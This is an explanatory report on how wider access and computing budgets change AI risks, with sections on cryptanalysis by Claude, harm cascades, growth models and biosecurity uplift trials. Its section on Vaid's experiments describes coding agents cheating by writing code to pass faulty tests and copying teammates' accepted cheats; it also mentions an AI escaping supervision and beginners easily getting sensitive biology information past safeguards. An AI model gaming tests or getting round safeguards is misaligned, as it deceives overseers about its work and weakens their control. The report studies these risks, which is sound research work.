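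When the models weren't told whether an answer was right, over 90% of runs on four of the five tests ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues also divided the number of tokens used in one long run among ten separate runs. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeded was much higher than the long run's on HealthBench (78% against 50%) and Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%), but only slightly higher on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from separate runs.

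In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out how many runs are best and compared four AI agents with the simple strategy of starting afresh each time and keeping the best result. With this strategy, nothing learned in one try carries over to the next. If one person makes 10 tries and another uses ten times the computing to make 100, each of the 110 tries is equally likely to be the best, so the second person has a 100/110 chance of winning, or about 91%.

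At first the agents did better than this, presumably because they built on their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four were improving more slowly than fresh tries would have. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length runs would beat a single long run about 82% of the time, and they also beat ten short ones. The best human programmers kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the slowdown seems to come from the agents rather than the problems.

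### The attack on HAWK

A case from July 2026 shows what a large budget can do with a very good model. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it over two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing.

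The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work.

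HAWK met both conditions for repeated tries. Several copies of the model worked at once, and when one rejected the main idea as hopeless, another made it work. Checking was easy because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, was harder to check. The model took a week and used about a billion tokens to find and refine the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

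According to Anthropic, language models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers, so no budget would have produced this result with them. The $100,000 is the cost of a successful search. Anthropic does not say how many searches failed, so the average cost of a discovery could be much higher.

Still, $100,000 is less than half the price of the eight H200 chips that could run a large open model in 2025. No plausible limit on the world's computing would prevent one search of that size, though it could reduce how many ran at once. Once the search succeeds, its result is knowledge. Anthropic published the attack with working code, which people can run without an AI model. If HAWK had been in wide use, the harm would have depended on who found the weakness first and whom they told.

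### Tools around the model

The team that attacked HAWK gave the model mathematical software and published research, and ran copies of it inside a program that let them exchange messages. Developers call this kind of program a scaffold. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that improvements like these make it hard to judge a model's danger before release.

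Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights matched OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini by cleverly combining its own answers. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

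A scaffold is software, so it spreads as easily as weights do. Goemans and colleagues note that a recipe for one "proliferates freely" once people know it. This spread weakens any limit on compute, because a better scaffold lets the same chips do more. If a government capped computing at today's level, each user's ability would still grow, and the cost of reproducing any given ability would keep falling.

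Some additions to a model are harder to copy, such as the secret data on software flaws or the specialised equipment that a state might combine with it. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Secret data can in principle be copied, but its owners have strong reasons to guard it. So two groups with the same weights and number of chips may still differ widely in what they can do.

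### Which risks a limit on compute could reach

A limit on total compute limits harm when an attacker's ability depends on how many model runs they can buy. Total compute hardly matters when one short answer is enough, because the first copy of a capable model can supply it. A 3,000-token answer costs about three cents at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the world could still produce one after losing 99% of its AI chips.

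Most of the main risks that Bengio and colleagues survey can be sorted this way, although the sorting is a matter of judgment.

| Risk | What it takes | Would less total compute reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass scams and personalised propaganda | Computing for every conversation | Yes |
| Automated break-ins at many companies | A long run for each target | Yes |
| Loss of jobs to AI | Computing for every task that people used to do | Yes |
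| A fake intimate image of one person | A small model and a home computer | Hardly |
| A missing step towards a biological or chemical weapon | A short answer from a capable model | Hardly |
| Attacks through newly discovered flaws | Long runs to find a flaw, very little to reuse it | Partly |
| Loss of control | A capable system and chips for it to run on | Partly |
| Domination by a company or state | Far more computing than anyone else has | Only if the limit falls on the strongest |

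Biological weapons could move to the middle of the table if an attacker needed a model to search through huge numbers of designs, because the amount of computing would then matter more. Even then, slow and expensive laboratory tests would prevent most of those tries from being useful, so the model's quality would probably still matter more than the amount of computing.

Loss of control is a mixed case. An AI system that escapes supervision needs chips to run, so a shortage would limit how many copies could work at once, but a single copy with access to the right systems might do great damage.

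Domination depends on each owner's share of the world's AI computing power rather than on the total. If every owner lost half their chips, the five American companies would still hold 71%.

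## Does wider access increase total use, and which harms grow with it?

Access to AI usually widens because the price falls or because someone makes it easier to use, such as by releasing a phone app in a new language. Either change tends to increase total use. Some harms, such as the strain on the electricity supply, grow roughly in proportion to use. Others can grow much faster, because AI systems share flaws and affect one another.

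### What a price cut does

Economists measure people's response to a price with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the amount they buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, then with P for the price, Q for the amount and k for a constant:

Q = k / P^ε

spending = P × Q = k × P^(1 − ε)

When the price falls, use rises as long as people respond to price at all. Spending rises only if use grows more than in proportion to the price cut, meaning that the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1.

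In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same condition applies to this Jevons effect, so if an engine burns a third less coal and its work becomes a third cheaper, total coal use rises only if ε is above 1.

Suppose a company spends $1,500 a month on 100 million tokens at $15 per million, and the price then drops to $10, a cut of the size Moonshot made with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

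| Elasticity | Tokens a month | Spending | Electricity if each token now needs a third less | Electricity if the seller just takes less profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 million | $1,225 | 82% of before | 122% of before |
| 1 | 150 million | $1,500 | 100% | 150% |
| 1.5 | 184 million | $1,837 | 122% | 184% |
| 2 | 225 million | $2,250 | 150% | 225% |

When a price falls because the seller takes less profit, each token still needs as much electricity as before, so even a small increase in use raises total electricity consumption. Open weights probably lower prices partly by reducing profit margins, since any company with enough chips can host the model and undercut the developer. Wider access can therefore increase resource use even when ε is well below 1.

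Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that ε is above 1 for AI. When tokens get cheaper, companies redesign their software to reason for longer, keep more text in memory and call on more tools. A company could therefore use many times more tokens without gaining customers. This seems plausible, but Zhang and Zhang support it with a mathematical proof and a simulation, neither of which measures how buyers behave. The growth in AI use doesn't settle the question either, because models improved while prices fell, so demand would have risen even at constant prices.

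Research on AI's environmental effects has mostly ignored systemic effects, such as people consuming more when something becomes more efficient. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies and found that only 11% considered such effects. Of the studies of particular applications, 92% described AI's effects as positive, compared with 53% of the studies that covered systemic effects.

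### How use is divided

Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures reported by its technology chief in Krikorian (2026), *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Closed models therefore bring in about 12 times as much revenue per unit of work. That ratio is believable because it falls within the range of AISI's price comparison for hacking runs. But Krikorian doesn't say how Mozilla measured "work", and nobody can fully count what people run on their own machines. Mozilla also signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

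As a rough estimate from these figures, if users of cheap open models had to pay 12 times as much and had an elasticity of only 0.5, they would cut their use by about 71%, and the world's total AI work would fall by nearly a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because closed models often do more with each token, and nobody knows whether one elasticity holds over such a large price change. Still, it suggests that open models add a lot of use that would not otherwise happen.

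The number of users is a poor guide to total use. Someone who asks a chatbot ten short questions a day might use 10,000 tokens. AISI estimated that an agent doing a week's worth of human work would use billions of tokens, at least as many as 100,000 of these people use in a day. At these rates, 10,000 such jobs a day would add at least as much use as a billion new chatbot users.

Use is also uneven between countries and occupations. Tokens are probably spread even more unevenly between countries than users are, because companies that run agents use so many. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Handa and colleagues that 37.2% of conversations with one popular assistant concerned computer and mathematical occupations.

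### Harms that grow in step with use

For a given model and chip, processing twice as many tokens takes about twice as much electricity, regardless of who the user is. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The projection implies growth of roughly 16% a year.

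Token use could grow much faster than that. If AI's electricity use doubled and the electricity needed per token fell by 90% over the same five years, token use would grow twentyfold.

The agency also expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging to hold back growth. While chips are scarce, wider access may raise the price of computing and push some existing users out more than it increases total use.

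Electricity is only part of the environmental harm. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that much of the risk comes from what people do with AI, and one of their case studies is oil and gas. Generating a million tokens uses the same electricity whether an engineer uses them to run a wind farm or to find more oil, but the resulting emissions are very different. So only AI's direct footprint grows with the amount of use regardless of its purpose.

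Mass fraud also grows roughly in step with use, but a small price cut could cause a large jump in fraud. If a scam message earns 2 cents on average and costs 3 cents to send, nobody profits from sending it. If the cost falls to 1 cent, it pays to send one to everybody.

### Shared flaws and cascades

When one model becomes dominant, its flaws appear simultaneously wherever people use it. Goemans and colleagues call this a monoculture and warn that testing a model before release cannot predict such effects, though they give no numbers.

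Suppose 100 hospitals each use AI to schedule emergency care, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the hospitals use unrelated models, one fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If they all use the same model with the same flaw, all 100 have a 1% chance of failing together each day. The average is still one failure per day, so if each failure did a fixed amount of harm, sharing a model wouldn't change the average harm.

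But simultaneous failures are usually worse, because ambulances can't divert patients to a hospital that is also down. If the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail, the expected harm is about 2 units a day with unrelated models and 100 with a shared one (a 1% chance of 100²). If another 100 hospitals adopt the shared model, use doubles but the expected harm quadruples to 400.

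Buying from different companies may help less than hoped, because the small Meta and Google models that Iyengar compared tended to fail on the same mathematics problems. If the same is true of larger models and other tasks, a market with many brands could still be close to a monoculture.

Failures can also cascade from one system to another, for example when trading agents react to each other's sales. Suppose each failing agent causes m others to fail on average. As long as m is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of:

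1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

Suppose each agent deals with six partners, and a failure has a 30% chance of spreading to any partner that is also an AI agent. If a quarter of the partners are AI agents, each failure causes an average of m = 6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.45 more, and one initial failure leads to about 1.8 in total. If half are AI agents, m is 0.9 and the total is 10. At 60%, m is above 1, and a failure can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect. Someone who had only seen AI spread through the first quarter of an industry could easily and wrongly conclude that cascades were a minor problem.

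### Misconduct that spreads between agents

Vaid tested whether bad behaviour spreads in a similar way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent acted honestly if it submitted correct code anyway or reported the fault, and cheated if it broke the instructions by writing code to pass the test.

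When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

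Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. This time, the record did not show whether code had been accepted.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

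The 44% and 2% figures come from comparing agents inside a network, so other differences between the agents could explain part of the gap. For instance, agents cheated more often after seeing honest neighbours fail. But in the smaller experiments, Vaid chose what each agent saw, and those results also suggest that exposure causes cheating.

Team size by itself had little effect on cheating. When agents had an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. So cheating could spread widely among a few thousand agents that build on each other's work, but may spread little among a million agents that customers run separately. Wider access makes the problem worse mainly if it connects more agents to one another.

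The problem may be less severe in practice. Every task had a test that no honest solution could pass, which is unusual, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The results also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although another study found that an earlier Opus model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

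### Can a richer world buy enough safety?

If AI makes society richer, society can spend more on protecting itself. Economists have modelled whether this could outweigh the added danger, usually defining "catastrophe" as human extinction or something about as bad.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology of level A lets people consume up to A. They actually consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption and risk are then:

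C = A × x

yearly risk of catastrophe = d × A^α × x^β

Here d is a constant, α measures how fast better technology adds danger, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces it. If α = 1 and β = 2, the risk doubles when technology doubles and people keep the same x. If they keep their old level of consumption and put all the gains into safety, the risk halves. They can hold the risk steady by cutting x by about 29%, which leaves them consuming 41% more than before.

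This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, even putting all the gains into safety wouldn't reduce the risk. Whether people will actually choose enough safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how well off consumption can make anyone, so rich people care more about staying alive than about buying more. They then accept rising risk while they are poor and pay to reduce it once they are rich. In the long run, with technology growing at rate g, the risk falls each year by:

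(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1)

With γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, that is 0.4% a year. In the simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and rises for about another 25 years before falling. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. If γ is 1 or less, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that stagnation is dangerous. If existential risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only 37%. Faster growth gets society through the dangerous period sooner, and jumping ahead by ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth may not help, though, if the danger comes from developing new technologies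 rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster just brings the same risks forward.

The shape of the risk curve is also a guess. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a curve in which risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. Risk would then triple if consumption rose from 10 to 1,000 units. With α = 1 and no safety effort, the same rise in consumption would multiply risk by 100.

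The main weakness of the growth model is that it assumes a single planner who always chooses the best safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and show what can happen without such a planner. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, x = 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, and the risk at any moment is A × x, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. A sudden widening of access could similarly outpace safety measures, because a developer can publish a model's weights in a day and governments may take years to respond.

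Rivalry could also stop rich societies from choosing safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a simpler formula, in which neither wealth nor safety spending affects the yearly risk. Each year of using advanced AI makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction, so the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). This treats the danger much like material throughput, since it depends only on the total amount of AI use. Society should stop when:

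value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g / δ

For an average American the left side is about 6, and it rises as people get richer. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right side is 10. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, society should not start using AI.

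Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2 and δ at 2%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to use AI for about five more years, accepting a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would refuse. Each would also be deciding for the other, because extinction would kill both.

Medical progress would make more risk acceptable. In a second version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With γ at 2, Jones found that faster growth alone justified a risk of up to 4.9%, and that the limit rose to 29% if AI also halved the death rate.

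Jones notes that the model leaves out people's ability to make AI safer or wait until it is safer. A later forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of pausing, and its corrected code shows that a pause is sometimes best.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) then added safety spending. The main example assumes that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. The best policy in that example is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, and most of the cases tested justify at least 1%, even if people care nothing about future generations. One percent of GDP is about $850 a year per American. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing all existential risks in 2020, or little more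 than a cent per person, though they think the estimate leaves out a lot.

The 15.8% depends on a guess about how much safety money can buy. It also assumes that everyone pays together. Jones gives a more cautious rule of thumb:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effect of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that if everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01%. If the world consisted of 100 equal countries and only one spent 1% more, the risk would fall by a hundredth as much. A country that counted only its own people's lives would want to spend about 0.018%, although each of the 100 would be better off if they all spent 1.8%.

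## Does each additional user add another chance of catastrophe?

The growth models give society as a whole a single yearly chance of catastrophe. Another way to estimate that chance is to start from individuals. Suppose N people each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each acts independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

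This is the formula for repeated tries again, with people in place of tries. If p is one in ten million, a typical person would need millions of years to cause a catastrophe, but a large enough crowd is still dangerous:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | 99.995% |

While the total risk is small, it is close to N × p, where N is the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and p is the chance that each of them does. The second thousand of these people add about as much risk as the first, much as warming rises with each tonne of carbon dioxide. People who use AI but still couldn't cause a catastrophe don't add to N.

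### How long a civilisation might last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this arithmetic to ask how long a civilisation survives once many people can destroy it. E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them uses it. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this to one half and solving for y gives:

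median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The average lifetime is always below 1 / (E × P). So if E grows tenfold and P stays the same, civilisation lasts a tenth as long.

Sotos puts today's E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 585,000 publications carried 1.56 million authors' names, and about 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more. These are the median survival times for two values of P:

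| Who could end civilisation | P = 1 in 10 million | P = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 700 years | 70,000 years |
| The 180,000 frequent authors | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| All 1.56 million authors | 4.5 years | 450 years |

Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries. If the number of actors able to end civilization grew by 2% a year, a median of 700 years would shrink to about 135.

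The PubMed figures are a weak guide to E. Writing a paper on genetics doesn't enable anyone to end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetics. Those who publish are a pool of skilled people whom some future discovery might make dangerous. PubMed also contains no information about P, which Sotos simply chose.

The long-run figures are especially sensitive to uncertainty about P. Sotos argues that any spread of P around its average would only shorten survival. That is correct if P varies from person to person, but not if everyone has the same P and we are unsure what it is. Take a million capable people over 50 years. If P is certainly 100 in a billion, civilisation has a 0.7% chance of surviving. If P is equally likely to be 1 or 199 in a billion, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is 48%. The risk in the first year hardly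 changes (9.1% instead of 9.5%).

### An invention that anyone could misuse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

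Bostrom's main example is an "easy nuke", a hypothetical nuclear explosive made from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce, so few governments and no private individuals have built one. Nobody knew they would be so hard to make until physicists worked out the details. Bostrom argues that if easy nukes had been possible, cities could not have lasted, because among billions of people a few would want to destroy one. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

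The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present condition of limited policing, weak global governance and widely varied motives. Bostrom considers very intrusive surveillance as a remedy but acknowledges that it could support tyranny. Reducing one risk this way could therefore make another, concentration of power, much worse.

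Nobody knows whether there is a technology that would make mass destruction easy for individuals. An engineered virus is the usual candidate, because it copies itself and its maker would not need a large factory. If making one were as easy as making the weapon in Bostrom's example, limiting access to AI would delay a catastrophe only briefly, since people would soon learn the method in other ways.

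### When well-meaning people disagree

A catastrophe can happen even if nobody intends harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some irreversible step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member judges, imperfectly, whether the step is a good idea. The step happens if even one of them is optimistic enough, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its value.

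Suppose ten laboratories each have a model whose release would do net harm of 1 unit. Each estimates the value of releasing it, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single laboratory would release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 58% with five laboratories and 82% with ten. This chance rises with the number of laboratories even if none of them becomes more reckless or races a rival.

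Sharing information helps a great deal. If the ten laboratories pooled their estimates and followed the average, they would release the model less than 0.1% of the time. But pooling helps less when the laboratories make the same mistakes, as people who read the same papers tend to do. If half the variance in their errors is common to all ten, the chance of a release is about 54% when each acts on its own estimate and 9% when they follow the average.

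They also have to abide by the result. A laboratory that hears nine objections and is still sure of itself can publish anyway. The paper therefore recommends a "principle of conformity", under which members defer to the group, for example by voting. But a timid group could suppress something valuable. If the release in the example would do 1 unit of good, at least one of ten laboratories acting independently would almost certainly go ahead with it, while a single laboratory would wrongly hold back 16% of the time.

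### Is the next user as dangerous as the last?

In practice, p varies from person to person. When the individual risks are small, the total yearly risk is roughly the sum of everyone's p, so the effect of wider access depends on who gets access next.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated one such risk, that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people able to do this by the share who would try in a year and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Righetti then considers a hypothetical AI that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan.

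| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Dividing each group's risk by its number of capable people gives a p of about 17 in a billion for the original group and 10 in a billion for the newcomers. These estimates are rough because the table's figures come from simulations. The newcomers' figure is lower because Righetti assumes that capable biology PhDs are more likely to try than other capable people.

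These estimates all rest on judgment. The 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the estimates, and their medians were 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. We can't check such numbers against history. Even if 89,000 people had been able to cause an epidemic for ten years and none had done so, that would only rule out a p above about 3 in a million, which is 200 times Righetti's figure.

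One could also argue that newcomers are more dangerous. An attacker now needs years of training, and people who want to kill strangers may rarely finish a biology PhD. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wants to cause a catastrophe, and 100,000 people have the skill. If desire and skill were unrelated, we would expect 0.1 people to have both, and fewer if the training deters people who want to cause a catastrophe. If an AI gave the skill to anyone who asked, up to 8,000 people could have both.

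Writers disagree about how many people intend to cause a catastrophe. The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available, and that bioterrorism has been so rare because of technical limits. But ordinary weapons are far easier to get, so attackers who simply want to kill have little reason to choose biological ones. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni is sceptical of the focus on home-made pandemics and cites a complaint that attention to lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined.

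Boko Haram militants have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for designing explosives, according to University of Cambridge research reported in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The companies behind several of these models vet users before giving them access to the most advanced biology capabilities. If vetting works, the first users have a very low p, and opening the same model to everyone adds people the vetting would have turned away.

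### What still stands between a person and a weapon

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether weak or powerful actors pose the greater biological danger. An attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row. Under the paper's assumptions, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

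As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes five steps. A million weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 90% chance. If everyone tried, about 10 weak actors and 59 strong ones would succeed. Removing one step would raise those numbers to about 100 and 66, a tenfold increase for the weak actors but only about 11% for the strong ones.

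People argue most about the step that requires practical laboratory skill, which scientists call tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They therefore think it risky to rely on attackers' inexperience.

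Materials are a separate barrier, and a chatbot cannot supply them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in the journal *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules can lower p for everyone, whether or not they use AI, but a way around them would raise everyone's p together. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that no single safeguard is enough and suggests combining access limits, screening, detection and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

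Nothing makes p fall automatically as N grows. In Righetti's scenario the risk rises sevenfold, so new defences would have to stop about 86% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring it back to its original level. Defenders will have better AI too, but they have to build, pay for and install what it designs. Britain has begun funding this work through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

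### Trials of AI help for beginners

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Researchers have since run larger controlled trials.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus.

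Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it), and they got further on most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

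So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Still, a rough 95% range calculated from the counts runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so the models are unlikely to have added the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, at least on these tasks. The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But a determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks.

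The result was very different for computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with AI. This is a little over a threefold increase; the widely repeated figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

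The beginners with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Assignment was also not fully random. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 mostly did one task each. The models alone often outscored the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give.

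The results of Anthropic's trials also changed between model generations. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, lists no significant benefit from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. In a 2025 trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so the exact ratio means little.

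Part of the reason such strong help on screen did so little in the lab is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. The original analysis suggested that, on one of the core tasks, 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had then succeeded, a rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination, which raises the success rate for the practical part to as much as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so others might have done worse with the same advice.

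Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models could therefore produce a different result.

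People with some training may benefit sooner than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that the help to experts matters more. If so, trials with novices could keep showing no effect while p rises among people who already have most of the skills.

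### What this implies for p

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the laboratory trial's results. They also asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of such an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

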